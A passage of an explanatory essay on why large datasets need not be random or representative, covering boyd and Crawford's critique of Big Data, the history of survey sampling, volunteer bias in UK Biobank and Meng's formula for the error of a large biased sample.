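# Large datasets, representativeness and provenance: boyd and Crawford's argument and the documentation of machine learning data

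## Random samples, representative samples and the claims made for Big Data

People who work with data usually want to know about something larger than the data. A polling firm interviews a thousand voters to report on a country, and an engineer trains a language model on pages copied from the web, hoping it will cope with whatever its users type. In both cases the result depends on how the data relate to the larger thing, and statisticians worked on that relation for much of the twentieth century. In *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012), danah boyd and Kate Crawford, both then at Microsoft Research, argued that a dataset with millions of entries may be neither random nor representative, and that anyone who makes statistical claims from it has to know where it came from and account for its weaknesses. They disagreed with some writers who had come to think, as search engines and social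 media produced records in unprecedented quantities during the 2000s, that this relation was no longer a problem.

"Random" and "representative" pass for ordinary words, and much of the disagreement about large datasets comes from using them loosely.

### Five terms

The *target population* is the whole set of people or things that a claim is about. If a head teacher says that most pupils walk to school, the target population is every pupil on the roll, including those off sick on the day of the count.

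A *random sample*, also called a probability sample, is a part of the target population drawn so that every member has a known chance of selection. A head teacher could draw one by writing each pupil's name on a slip, shaking the slips in a box and pulling out fifty. The first fifty pupils through the gate would be a haphazard sample, which people often call random in conversation. Nobody could say what chance each pupil had of being included, and pupils who come by bus arrive together. The chances in a random sample need not be equal. A survey may pick one villager in ten and one city dweller in a hundred, as long as the analyst knows both rates and gives each city answer ten times the weight of a village answer.

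*Selection bias* is the error that arises when the chance of being in the data depends on the thing being measured. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives the example of a survey that asks working-class families to send in returns of their income and spending. Families who cannot keep accounts will mostly be missing, and if they are poorer than the rest, the average income in the returns will be too high. The textbook adds that it is almost impossible to tell how under-represented such families are, because the returns received contain no information about the missing ones.

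*Provenance* is the record of where data came from, who collected it and how, and what anyone has done to it since. A second-hand car with a full service book has a provenance, because the buyer can look up its earlier owners, its repairs and its mileage at each service. A car without a service book may run just as well, but the buyer has to take that on trust.

The *collection context* is the setting, purpose and rules under which someone produced and gathered the data. A man's weight on his dating profile may differ by several kilos from his weight on a clinic's chart, yet both could end up in a column headed "weight". Good provenance records the context, which a later user cannot see from the column alone.

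### Why a small sample can describe a large population

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, explains why random sampling works by comparing it to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred the pot well, one spoonful is enough to judge the flavour, however large the pot.

Stirring works because it leaves the contents of the spoon to chance, wherever the spoon goes in. Chance errors tend to cancel as the spoon gets bigger, and the size of the pot hardly matters. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the average of a random sample and the average of the population, is roughly σ/√n, where σ measures how much members of the population differ from one another and n is the number sampled. The formula leaves out the size of the population, which requires only a small correction that matters when the sample includes a large share of the population.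 If a population splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, a random sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so about 95 such samples in 100 will land within roughly three points of the truth. These figures are nearly the same for a city of 100,000 people and a country of 100 million.

Random selection does essentially the same job for a human population as stirring does for a pot of soup, as Meng puts it, because it removes the link between a person's characteristics and their chance of being picked. Where that link remains, a larger sample doesn't fix the problem, just as a ladle of soup from the top of an unstirred pot holds more than a teaspoon but still misses whatever has sunk. Meng gives a formula for the size of the resulting error, in which population size matters much more than it does under random sampling.

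### From a representative sample to a representative method

At the end of the nineteenth century, most official statisticians believed that the only proper way to describe a country was to count all of it. For matters too detailed for a census, investigators closely studied a few households or factories. Bethlehem (2009), in *The rise of survey sampling*, traces these studies to the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet's idea of the "average man". Investigators considered it enough to collect information on typical people, and they avoided extreme ones.

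At the International Statistical Institute's meeting in Bern in August 1895, Anders Kiær, director of the Norwegian statistical bureau, proposed using a sample large and varied enough to be a miniature of the country, with its rich and poor as well as its average citizens. *Den repræsentative Undersøgelsesmethode*, a lecture he gave in 1897, describes two attempts. For the first, he took the Norwegian census forms of about 11,400 men in 128 rural districts and 23 towns who were reaching the ages of 17, 22, 27 and so on, and whose surnames began with certain letters. He then compared them with the full census. Farmers, for instance, were 20.7 per cent of the rural men in the sample and 21.3 per cent in the census.

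The reception in Bern was mostly hostile. The Bavarian statistician von Mayr said that there should be no calculation where observation was possible, and the Austrian Rauchberg saw no future in anything less than a complete count. By 1925 the objection had nearly died out, and the Institute's meeting that year accepted both random and deliberate selection of samples, according to a short history by the statistician Ken Brewer.

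Kiær's figures illustrate problems that the later debate over Big Data would raise again. His rule for selecting men by age looked neutral, but many older men had given the census a round number, 60 or 70, so a rule that picked 62 and 67 missed them. In the countryside, men aged 60 and over made up 19.0 per cent of the census but 16.6 per cent of the sample. The error came from the context in which the data were collected, specifically how people had answered the census, and no one could have found it by studying the sampling rule alone.

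The second warning is that a larger sample can be less accurate. For Kiær's other survey, enumerators went from house to house, and its urban part covered about 9,100 men, roughly twice as many as the urban part of the first. Among townsmen aged 25 to 30, the census had 47 per cent married, the smaller sample 53 per cent and the larger one 61 per cent. Kiær suspected that enumerators had trouble finding young single men at home. This is selection bias, which sampling from census forms avoided because it did not depend on who was at home.

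He concluded that the method of selection was "of far greater importance" than the size of the sample, and that a smaller number of properly representative observations was better than a much larger number of unrepresentative ones. He also asked, in 1897, that every partial survey document in detail how its sample was made up, so that readers could judge how representative it was.

Kiær's argument was weakest in its claim that a sample that agreed with the census on occupation, age and marriage was very likely to be right about matters the census had never covered. An Italian project of the 1920s cast doubt on that claim. The statisticians Gini and Galvani had to save a sample of the 1921 census before the original sheets were destroyed, and they wanted it to serve research that nobody had yet thought of. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics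 matched those of Italy as a whole. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, reports that the seven averages agreed well, but averages of other characteristics often agreed poorly. The spread of values around the average agreed even less well, even for the seven. Gini and Galvani came to doubt that "a generally representative sample" had any precise meaning.

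Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician, answered by calling a *method* of sampling representative if it lets the statistician assign a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value, to every possible sample. Whatever the unknown properties of the population, these intervals must be wrong no more often than a limit fixed in advance, such as one time in a hundred. Random sampling meets this condition, but deliberate selection does not, because its accuracy rests on assumptions that only a much fuller inquiry could test. Neyman allowed that a purposely chosen sample may sometimes give perfect results, but he attributed these to the investigator's intuition and good luck.

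A sample that meets this definition can still be an unlucky draw. Thomsen and Zhang (2023), in *A prediction approach to representative sampling*, sum up the change as "no randomization, no representativeness". By that standard many of today's large datasets are not representative, since nobody drew them at random. They may still be very useful. Meng says it would be foolish to ignore data like the wage records from American unemployment insurance, which cover more than 90 per cent of the workforce but leave out federal employers. People who use such data lack Neyman's guarantee and have to find another reason to trust them.

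### What "representative" can mean

Other meanings of "representative" remained in use after Neyman's. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the word through statistics and politics into present-day computing and finds that it has no single precise meaning. Four of the meanings it describes matter most for data.

"Representative" sometimes means typical. Chasalow and Levy give the example of Helen and Robert Lynd's *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The Lynds looked for a city "as representative as possible" of American life, chose one whose population they called unusually homogeneous, and left Black residents out of their results. Newspapers still treated the book as a portrait of the nation. Researchers can choose a typical case to fit their own idea of what is normal, and readers can't detect this from the case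 alone.

"Representative" can also describe a sample that is a miniature of the population, in Kiær's sense, with each group making up the same share of both. Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can match the population on every characteristic at once, let alone on every combination of them, so someone has to decide which characteristics matter.

A third sense is coverage, meaning that the dataset includes every relevant group in numbers large enough to learn something about it. Coverage can conflict with proportion. If one person in a hundred belongs to some group, a proportionate sample of 1,000 people includes about ten of its members, which may be too few to check whether a face-recognition program works on their faces. Collecting equal numbers from every group solves that problem, but the dataset then cannot be used without reweighting to estimate how common each group is. Some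 machine learning researchers call such a dataset "user-representative".

The fourth is accurate inference, a broader definition derived from Neyman's. A sample is representative in this sense if there is a sound way to draw conclusions about the population from it. A lopsided sample qualifies if the analyst knows the chances of selection and weights for them.

A dataset can be representative in one sense, or of one population, and unrepresentative in another. In machine learning, developers commonly set aside a random part of their dataset, train the program on the rest and test it on the part they kept back. The test part represents the dataset it came from, but a good test score does not show that the dataset represents the people who will use the program. This is harder to establish because the data comes from the past and the users are in the future. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the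 word *representative* "can rarely stand alone". A claim that a sample is representative is safer when it names the population and the purpose.

### The claim that the numbers speak for themselves

In June 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of the technology magazine *Wired*, published *The End of Theory*, an essay that treated most of these worries as outdated. Anderson (2008) argued that petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) had changed what science needed. In his account, researchers had always built a model of how something works and then tested it, because a correlation between two things might be a coincidence. Now, he wrote, "Correlation is enough." Researchers could feed the data to large computers without a hypothesis and let algorithms find the patterns. He said nobody needs to know why people do what they do, because companies can track what they do with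 great accuracy: "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves."

Anderson's evidence came from Google and the biologist J. Craig Venter. Google ranked web pages by counting the links between them, with no theory of what makes a page good, and translated languages that its software did not "know" in any ordinary sense. Venter sequenced genetic material from sea water and air, and found thousands of unknown species by spotting sequences unlike any on record.

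These are real successes, but neither depends much on how a sample relates to a target population. When Google ranks web pages by links on the web, the data are nearly the same as the thing being studied. Venter's discoveries were claims that something exists, which a single specimen can establish however it was collected. But the truth of a claim about how common a species is, or about what most people think, depends on what the collector missed. Anderson's essay does not discuss sampling. He does mention context but puts it last, writing that the new scale "forces us to view data mathematically first and establish a context for it later". Anyone who takes provenance seriously would reverse that order, because the context of collection is often lost by the time someone wants it.

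boyd and Crawford made the belief itself part of their definition. Big Data, which they write with capitals, is in their usage a combination of the technology for gathering and linking large datasets, the analysis that people do with them, and a "mythology": the widespread belief that large datasets offer a higher form of knowledge, with an "aura of truth, objectivity, and accuracy". They quote Anderson's sentence about the numbers, ask whether numbers do speak for themselves, and answer "no".

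## What boyd and Crawford argued in 2012

That "no" rests on an argument that boyd and Crawford first presented at a symposium of the Oxford Internet Institute on 21 September 2011, under the title *Six Provocations for Big Data* (2011). *Information, Communication & Society* published the revised article in 2012. As social scientists who studied social media, they expected some of the pitfalls they described to seem obvious to their colleagues but to surprise people from other disciplines.

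The six provocations are that Big Data changes what counts as knowledge, that claims about its objectivity and accuracy are misleading, that bigger data are not always better data, that data lose their meaning out of context, that data are not ethical to use just because they are accessible, and that unequal access divides researchers into the data-rich and the data-poor. The second, third and fourth concern what a person can conclude from a dataset.

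### Objectivity

The sentence about millions of entries that need not be "random or representative" appears under objectivity rather than size. There boyd and Crawford argued that everyone who handles data interprets it, contrary to the common belief that researchers who work with numbers produce facts while those who work with interviews and observation produce interpretations. Before counting anything in social media posts, a researcher has to clean the data by deciding which attributes to count and which to ignore. For example, someone counting complaints about a train company must decide whether a complaint that 500 people pass on is one complaint or 500, and collecting more posts won't settle that.

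Large datasets from the internet also have gaps, because services go down and records get lost. Researchers have to account for these and other weaknesses, however large the dataset is.

Large datasets also bring a danger that boyd and Crawford call apophenia, which means seeing patterns where none exist. They cite David Leinweber, who showed in 2007 that data mining could find a strong correlation between the S&P 500 index of American shares and butter production in Bangladesh. If a computer compares enough series of numbers, some will rise and fall together by chance. This error is easier to catch than selection bias. A researcher can check whether butter production still tracks shares in later years, but later records from a skewed source do not expose the skew, because they leave out the same people.

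### The Twitter case

boyd and Crawford's main example is Twitter, the service now called X. Its posts were easy to collect, and by 2012 researchers had used them to study daily moods, reactions to television events and political uprisings. News reports on this research tended to dwell on how many millions of "people" it covered. Suppose a researcher has ten million tweets about an election and wants to know what the public thinks. boyd and Crawford describe a series of gaps between the tweets and the public.

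Twitter's users are not people in general. They are a particular subset, and they do not represent the population of the world.

Accounts are also not the same as users. Some people have several accounts, some share an account, and others read Twitter on the web without ever opening one. Bots, which are programs that post automatically, run other accounts.

Many account holders also post nothing. Twitter said in 2011 that 40 per cent of its active users signed in just to read. MIT Technology Review's *With Big Data Comes Big Responsibilities*, a report on the argument, says the posts may therefore come from a certain type of person. Silent users might hold the same opinions as those who post, but researchers cannot tell from the tweets.

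Some tweets never reach researchers. Users can protect their accounts, which keeps their tweets out of the public stream, and one estimate put protected accounts at under 10 per cent of the total. If the company also filters out spam and references to pornography, a study of how often people tweet about various topics will be inaccurate, however many tweets it covers. Even the "firehose", the stream that in theory held every public tweet, lacked some that anyone could read on the web.

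Finally, very few researchers had the firehose. Most worked from the "gardenhose", roughly 10 per cent of public tweets, or the "spritzer", roughly 1 per cent, and Twitter did not disclose how it chose them. boyd and Crawford suggest that the company might, for example, have drawn tweets at random, taken the first few thousand in each hour, or taken them from one part of the network. One per cent of several hundred million tweets, drawn at random, would describe the whole stream with almost no chance error. The first few thousand in each hour would over-represent accounts that post on the hour, including automated ones, and a sample from one part of the network might cover only a single community of friends.

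How much each gap matters depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to know what was said on Twitter can ignore the difference between users and the public, but still needs to know how the tweets were filtered and sampled. Someone writing about public opinion has to account for all the gaps.

boyd and Crawford described what could go wrong. They did not measure how far any gap had distorted a published result, and when they asked whether the streams represented all public tweets, they answered "Perhaps, but not necessarily". Other researchers later compared the samples with the full stream. boyd and Crawford overstated the point when they wrote that the size of a dataset is "meaningless" unless one takes the sample into account, because a larger dataset still reduces chance error and lets researchers detect rare things and small effects.

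The *Technology Review* report contrasted their view with that of Peter Norvig of Google, who said that with enough data even the worst algorithm does far better than it could with a smaller dataset. Both can be right, because Norvig was talking about how well a program performs a task, while boyd and Crawford were talking about whether a statement is true of a population.

### Combined sources, small studies and lost context

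Researchers often link datasets, and boyd and Crawford thought this called for extra care. They quote Jesper Anderson, co-founder of the financial data store FreeRisk, who said that every source is prone to error and that combining sources magnifies the problem. For example, if two databases each cover 80 per cent of a population and their gaps are unrelated, only 64 per cent of people will appear in both. boyd and Crawford did not object to combining data in itself. They cite work by Alessandro Acquisti and Ralph Gross, who worked out individuals' Social Security numbers from public databases, as a powerful demonstration of what linked data can reveal.

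They also defended very small studies. Tiffany Veinot followed a single worker, a vault inspector at a hydroelectric company, to see how someone in that job finds and uses information. Earlier research had mostly looked at office workers who adopted new technology early, and Veinot's study changed what the field meant by "information practices". One inspector cannot be a representative sample, but the study, like Craig Venter's discovery of unknown species, showed that something existed that others had overlooked.

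boyd and Crawford argue that what a record means depends on its context. Sociologists and anthropologists had long used interviews, surveys and observation to map people's personal networks, the relationships they form and maintain. Phones and social media offered two substitutes. An *articulated network* comes from lists people make, such as address books and "Friends" on a social network site. A *behavioural network* comes from traces of what they do, such as whom they text and whose phone is near theirs. boyd and Crawford warn against treating either as a map of personal ties. People add strangers and celebrities to their lists for many reasons. Phone data may show that workers spend more time with colleagues than with their spouses, but that does not mean the colleagues matter more to them.

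Better sampling would not make call records a measure of how close two people are. Even a log of every call in a country, which would have no selection bias as a record of calls, would not show this. An analyst who knows that the phone company kept the log for billing is less likely to misread it as a record of closeness.

### The duty to account for data

The Twitter case leads boyd and Crawford to conclude that researchers must understand, and "publicly account for", the limits of a dataset, the limits on which questions they can ask of it, and which interpretations are appropriate. Identifying the limits on questions takes more than listing defects, since a dataset with no errors may still be the wrong one for a question.

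They do not list questions for this public account to answer, or say where the answers should appear or who should check them. The datasheet, a fixed set of questions for dataset creators, came some years later.

The duty also falls mainly on the analyst, although in boyd and Crawford's own example the analyst could not carry it out. Only Twitter knew how it chose the 1 per cent, so a careful analyst in 2012 could only state that the method was unknown outside the company. In their provocation about access, boyd and Crawford observe that large data companies have no responsibility to make their data available, and that researchers without access cannot evaluate the methods of those who have it. They do not say that a company releasing a sample should explain how it drew it.

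### An objection from epidemiology

Epidemiologists were also arguing about representativeness at about the same time. In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) were replying to colleagues who thought a study without a representative sample was hardly worth doing, not to boyd and Crawford. Two advisers to the US National Children's Study had resigned when a change of design threatened its representativeness. If Rothman and colleagues are right, a dataset that is not "random or representative", in boyd and Crawford's words, may have nothing wrong with it.

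They accept that opinion polls and some public-health work need representative samples, but argue that scientists mostly want general statements about nature. A representative sample yields a statement about one population at one time. To reach general statements, researchers need to control for confounding variables, which are other factors tied to both the suspected cause and the outcome. If smokers also drink more than other people, for example, a study of smoking has to separate the effects of smoking and drinking. An immunologist who experiments on hamsters deliberately picks very unusual ones instead of a representative sample, because animals that are alike in everything except the treatment make its effect easier to see.

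Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher also argued that a representative sample is not the way to find out whether an effect differs between groups. They defended this point against the epidemiologists Stang and Jöckel in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups* (2014). Studying several deliberately chosen groups, such as separate age bands, may reveal an effect that disappears when researchers pool everyone into one sample.

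Several published replies largely agreed. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, separated *internal validity*, whether a study has correctly identified cause and effect among its own participants, from *external validity*, whether the result applies to others. If a study lacks internal validity, its conclusions are probably wrong, so whether they apply to others doesn't matter. Doctors treat patients based on trials done in other countries many years earlier, and geneticists apply findings from fruit flies to humans. But when a study measures how common something is, Elwood called representativeness "critical". The National Children's Study had mixed the two purposes, since its stated objectives concerned causes while its name and original sampling plan implied that it would describe the nation's children.

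Nohr and Olsen (2013), in *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, added evidence from the Danish National Birth Cohort. Only about 60 per cent of those invited joined, and 40 to 50 per cent of participants skipped particular follow-ups, yet links between exposures and outcomes differed little from those in the source population. But Nohr and Olsen pointed out that the strength of a link depends on how common the other contributing causes are, so a researcher who wants to estimate that strength in a particular population has reason to sample that population at random.

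A weakness of the hamster comparison is that hamsters do not volunteer, and an experimenter decides which of them receive the treatment. In a study that only observes volunteers, both the suspected cause and the outcome may affect who joins, which can create a link between them that does not exist outside the study.

Suppose that exercise and good health are unrelated in a population of 4,000 people, where half exercise and half of each group is healthy. Two per cent of the unhealthy non-exercisers join a study, and exercise and good health each add five percentage points to the chance of joining. The study then has 120 healthy and 70 unhealthy exercisers, and 70 healthy and 20 unhealthy non-exercisers. Among these volunteers, 63 per cent of exercisers are healthy, against 78 per cent of non-exercisers, so exercise looks harmful. A population a thousand times larger would produce the same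 percentages. Statisticians call participation a *collider* here because exercise and health both affect it.

### UK Biobank as a test

Elwood's example of a study that did not need representative participants was UK Biobank, a British database of health records, measurements and biological samples. (UK Biobank had helped to fund Gallacher, one of the three authors Elwood was commenting on.) The database makes a good test because it is very large, thousands of papers use it, and the population it was drawn from is unusually well documented.

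Between 2006 and 2010 UK Biobank wrote to 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69 on National Health Service registers who lived within about 25 miles of one of 22 assessment centres. Of these, 503,317 (5.45 per cent) joined. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues compared the participants with people who had not joined and with national surveys in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (2017). The share of invited people who took part was 8.3 per cent in the least deprived areas and 3.1 per cent in the most deprived. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15 per cent of participants smoked, against 22 per cent nationally. At ages 70 to 74, participants' death rate was 46 per cent below the national rate for men and 56 per cent below it for women.

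A group like UK Biobank's participants is unsuitable for estimating how common an illness is in the population. The 2025 study *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population* found that new cancers were 10 per cent less frequent among participants than in the population, and that new cancers of the lung, cervix and oesophagus were more than 30 per cent less frequent. Fry and colleagues did not claim that the participants could be used for such estimates, but they held, as Elwood had, that links between exposures and diseases could still apply widely.

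At first the evidence supported them. In *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank*, Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020) compared UK Biobank with 18 English and Scottish studies that had much higher response rates. Well-established risk factors predicted deaths from particular causes to a similar degree in both. *Associations between multimorbidity and adverse health outcomes in UK Biobank* (2022) compared UK Biobank with routine medical records and also found similar links between particular long-term conditions and death. However, estimates were unreliable for conditions that few participants had and for people with many conditions.

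Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared UK Biobank's participants with a random extract from the 2011 census, which 95 per cent of people had answered. To represent everyone UK Biobank had invited, they kept only the 687,491 people in the extract who were the right age and lived in its recruitment areas. They then compared 21 associations between pairs of characteristics, such as age, health, education and employment, in the two datasets. All 21 differed by far more than chance could explain. The association between poor health and being out of work was about three-fifths as strong among the volunteers as in the census, and some associations were reversed. In the census, people born before 1950 were about five percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health, but among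 the volunteers they were about half a point less likely.

The same team tried to correct the bias by weighting the data. They used the characteristics recorded in both datasets to estimate each participant's chance of joining, and gave more weight to participants from groups that seldom joined. Survey samplers do the same when they sample villagers and city dwellers at different rates, except that they know the chances of selection and this team had to estimate them. Weighting removed 87 per cent of the bias on average, but that figure overstates how well the weights work, because the team tested them on the same characteristics they had used to build them. When they rebuilt the weights without the two characteristics in each association, the correction fell to 69 per cent, which is a better guide to how well the weights would work for characteristics the census did not record.

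Weighting also reduces precision. Once weighted, the 491,268 participants in the analysis gave, on average, about as much information as a representative sample of 157,000, or 32 per cent of the original size. This figure reflects only the lost precision, on the assumption that the weights have corrected the bias.

These results conflict less with those of Batty and colleagues than they seem to. Van Alten and colleagues chose characteristics that strongly affect whether a person volunteers, which is where distortion is most likely. Weighting only slightly changed most of the links they found between lifestyle and death, but physical activity was an exception. Before weighting, people who did none died at 1.34 times the rate of those who did more than seven and a half hours a week, and after weighting at 2.03 times. The invented example above errs in the same direction, with inactive volunteers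 looking healthier than inactive people in general.

Genetic studies can also be biased by who takes part, because genes can influence who volunteers, even though lifestyle doesn't change a person's genes. Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, weighted the participants to match a national health survey and repeated the analysis for 19 traits. No variant changed the direction of its effect, and estimates of how much genes account for a trait changed by at most five percentage points. Genetic correlations, which measure how much two traits share genetic influences, shifted more. The correlation between insomnia and risk-taking rose from 0.02 to 0.31. Only five of the 153 pairs of traits differed by more than chance could explain, and education appeared in them most often.

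*Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* (2025) points out that common genetic variants outside the sex chromosomes appear to predict sex in UK Biobank and among customers of the testing company 23andMe, but not in datasets that enrol people more passively. This is hard to explain except by participation, because biologists know of nothing that could make men and women differ in how common these variants are. The likely reason is that genes linked to volunteering affect men and women differently. The direction of the bias for other traits is still disputed. The 2025 study found that correcting for it raised effect sizes and heritability estimates, whereas in the analysis by Schoeler and colleagues weighting reduced more effects than it enlarged.

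All these corrections relied on provenance. UK Biobank had recorded whom it invited, from where and at what ages, and the census had asked nearly everybody many of the same questions. An analyst holding the 1 per cent stream of tweets could not have calculated such weights, because they did not know how the tweets were selected and had no list of the people behind the accounts. Rothman and colleagues' objection counts against requiring data to be representative, but not against requiring researchers to know where the data came from, which matters most to those who want to do without representativeness.

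### Which claims need a representative sample

Representativeness is most clearly needed for claims about how common something is in a population, or what the average is. These claims require a random sample, or weights based on good knowledge of who is missing. *Applying results from clinical trials*, an article about tranexamic acid, a drug for severely injured patients, recommends surveying a representative sample to learn what proportion of injured patients receive the drug. To learn whether the drug works, it recommends assigning it at random to a large number of patients, who need not resemble everyone who will later take it.

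Prediction depends on representative data more than the debate over causes might suggest. Schooling and Jones (2014), in *Is representativeness the right question?*, noted that tools for predicting fatal heart disease use the same risk factors in different European countries but need separate models for places with high and low rates. As rates change, the models need new representative data. The 2025 paper *Colorectal cancer risk prediction using a simple multivariable model* nonetheless justifies using UK Biobank by saying that its results on exposures and diseases generalise "because of the vast size of the resource", and because exposures vary a good deal among participants. The second reason is partly sound, since researchers cannot study an exposure that hardly varies. The first is the belief that boyd and Crawford set out to challenge. If the volunteers a model learned from get less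 cancer than other people, its estimates of a person's cancer risk will tend to be too low, however many volunteers there were.

Causal claims do not require a representative sample. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the comparison is sound among those who took part. For observational data, *Genetic predictors of participation in optional components of UK Biobank*, a 2021 paper, states that an analysis is unbiased if participation is unrelated to the outcome after accounting for the other variables in the model. Researchers can rarely check this condition from the participants alone, and the paper warns that when it fails, they usually cannot work out the exact size or direction of the bias.

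A correct causal finding from one population may hold only partly in another. A drug that halves deaths in one country may do less in another where patients reach hospital later. Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, therefore proposes that researchers name the target population and report how well the finding transfers to it, given the differences that alter the effect, instead of asking whether a sample is representative in general. He adds that researchers often cannot identify the population that produced phone, search engine and social media records, and that the companies holding these data limit access to them. boyd and Crawford described the same problem with Twitter data in 2012.

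## The mathematics of a large biased sample

boyd and Crawford gave no way to work out how far wrong a large unrepresentative dataset might be. The formula in Meng's 2018 paper does this for any sample, random or not.

### Three factors

Suppose half of a city's 1,000,000 adults support a plan to close the centre to cars. A newspaper invites everyone to answer a poll. Eleven per cent of supporters and 9 per cent of opponents reply, which makes 55,000 answers in favour and 45,000 against. Based on these 100,000 answers, the newspaper reports 55 per cent support, which is five percentage points too high.

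Meng's formula uses two numbers for every adult in the city, including the 900,000 who never replied. The first, G, is 1 for a supporter and 0 for an opponent. The second, R, is 1 if the newspaper has the person's answer and 0 if it doesn't. N is the number of adults, and n is the number of answers.

The poll result is the average of G among people whose R is 1. This equals the citywide average of R × G divided by the citywide average of R, which here is 0.055 divided by 0.1, or 0.55.

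Subtracting the true average of G leaves the average of R × G minus the product of the averages of R and G, all divided by the average of R. The part before the division is the covariance of R and G, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the city the covariance is 0.055 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, and dividing by 0.1 gives the error of 0.05.

A covariance always equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of G is σ. R takes only the values 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), where f is n/N, the share of the population in the sample. Dividing by f and tidying up leaves:

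sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The first factor, ρ, is the *data defect correlation*, the correlation across the whole population between being recorded in the data and the value being measured. It is positive if people with high values are more likely to be in the data, and negative if they are less likely. Meng calls it the measure of data quality. The second factor measures data quantity, and falls to zero when the data include everyone. The third, σ, measures the difficulty of the problem. If everybody held the same opinion, σ would be zero and one answer would be enough. In the city example, the three factors are 0.033, 3 and 0.5, which multiply to about 0.05.

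The identity is exact algebra and assumes nothing about how people came to be in the data. It gives the actual error of one dataset rather than the typical error over many hypothetical repetitions. Meng (2022), in *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, traces the covariance step to a 1954 paper by Hartley and Ross.

### What 100,000 answers are worth

Most researchers would ignore a correlation of 0.033 between two traits. Its effect here is easier to judge as an *effective sample size*, the size of the simple random sample that would be as accurate, on average, as the data in hand. This is very nearly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², or 100 for the city. A random sample of 100 people does have a standard error of five points when opinion splits evenly. The newspaper could have learned as much by drawing 100 names at random from a complete list of adults and getting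 an answer from each.

Suppose the newspaper runs a reminder campaign that doubles both response rates, to 22 and 18 per cent. It now has 200,000 answers, 110,000 of them in favour, and still reports 55 per cent. The quantity factor has fallen from 3 to 2, but the data defect correlation has risen from 0.033 to 0.05, so the effective sample size is still 100. Further reminders do not reduce the error as long as the response rates of supporters and opponents stay in the ratio of 11 to 9. Even when every supporter in the city has replied, along with 82 per cent of opponents, the newspaper has about 909,000 answers and the result is still 55 per cent.

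Unlike the effective sample size that van Alten and colleagues worked out for UK Biobank, Meng's counts the bias as well.

### Why population size comes back

The identity shows why population size hardly matters under random sampling. Random selection does not depend on anyone's opinion, so the data defect correlation is zero on average and differs from zero in any single sample only by chance. Its typical size is about 1/√N, or 0.001 in the city. When this is multiplied by the quantity factor and σ, N almost cancels, leaving the familiar standard error, σ/√n.

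When people choose whether to reply, the data defect correlation does not shrink as the population grows, so it does not cancel the effect of N. The poll's error divided by the standard error of a random sample of the same size is ρ√(N − 1), which is about 33 for the city. In a city of ten million with the same response rates, the newspaper would get a million answers and the same five-point error. But a random sample of a million would be far more accurate than one of 100,000, so the error would be about 105 standard errors. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations. For a given data defect correlation, the error relative to a random sample's grows with the square root of the population, although the error in points need not grow.

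Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied Meng's method to a survey of 60,000 people around the 2024 US presidential election, using the raw sample before the organisers' final weighting. The survey covered states with very different populations, and state samples ranged from 85 people in Vermont to 4,222 in Texas. For estimating Donald Trump's share of the vote, the effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state. The survey had reached a roughly similar, tiny share of voters in each state, so the thousands of extra respondents in Texas added almost nothing to the effective sample size.

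The usual 95 per cent confidence interval would show the newspaper's readers none of this, because it accounts only for chance. With 100,000 answers it runs from about 54.7 to 55.3 per cent, and with 200,000 it narrows to about 54.8 to 55.2. The true figure of 50 is far outside both, and the second interval is more misleading because it looks more precise. Meng named this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

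A small biased poll does less harm than a large one. If only 100 people had replied, with supporters over-represented to the same degree, the interval would extend about ten points either side of the estimate and would contain the truth roughly 84 per cent of the time. With 1,000 replies it would do so about 12 per cent of the time, and with 10,000 practically never. The small poll is just as biased, but its wide interval better reflects how little the newspaper knows.

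### Size as a share of the population

This mathematics supports boyd and Crawford on most points, but it is a further reason to qualify their description of size as "meaningless". Size matters through f, the share of the population in the data. A complete and accurate record has no error of this kind, whatever process created it, because nobody is missing. When the data cover more than the city's 10 per cent but not everyone, the benefit of more answers depends on who gives them.

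| Share of the city that answers | Error if the correlation stays at 0.033 | Error if response rates stay in the ratio 11 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 20% | 3.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 50% | 1.7 points | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 0.6 points | 5.0 points |

Both columns are possible. An analyst who points to high coverage as a reason for trust is assuming something closer to the middle column.

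Statisticians had asked Meng's question in a practical form, which was whether a 1 per cent survey with a 60 per cent response rate is more trustworthy than self-reported administrative records covering 80 per cent of the population. The survey reaches 0.6 per cent of the population, so its quantity factor is about 26 times that of the records. The records are therefore more accurate unless their data defect correlation is more than 26 times the survey's. If the records covered half the population, this threshold would fall to about 13 times.

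Meng then calculated this for a population the size of the American electorate. If refusals have raised the survey's correlation to five times what random sampling would typically produce, the 80 per cent dataset is more accurate than the survey when its own correlation is below about 0.0068, and the 50 per cent dataset when its correlation is below 0.0034. Polls before the 2016 presidential election had correlations of around 0.005 for Trump's vote, so Meng would trust the first dataset and doubt the second, although both would hold more than 100 million records.

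### Why the sample alone is not enough

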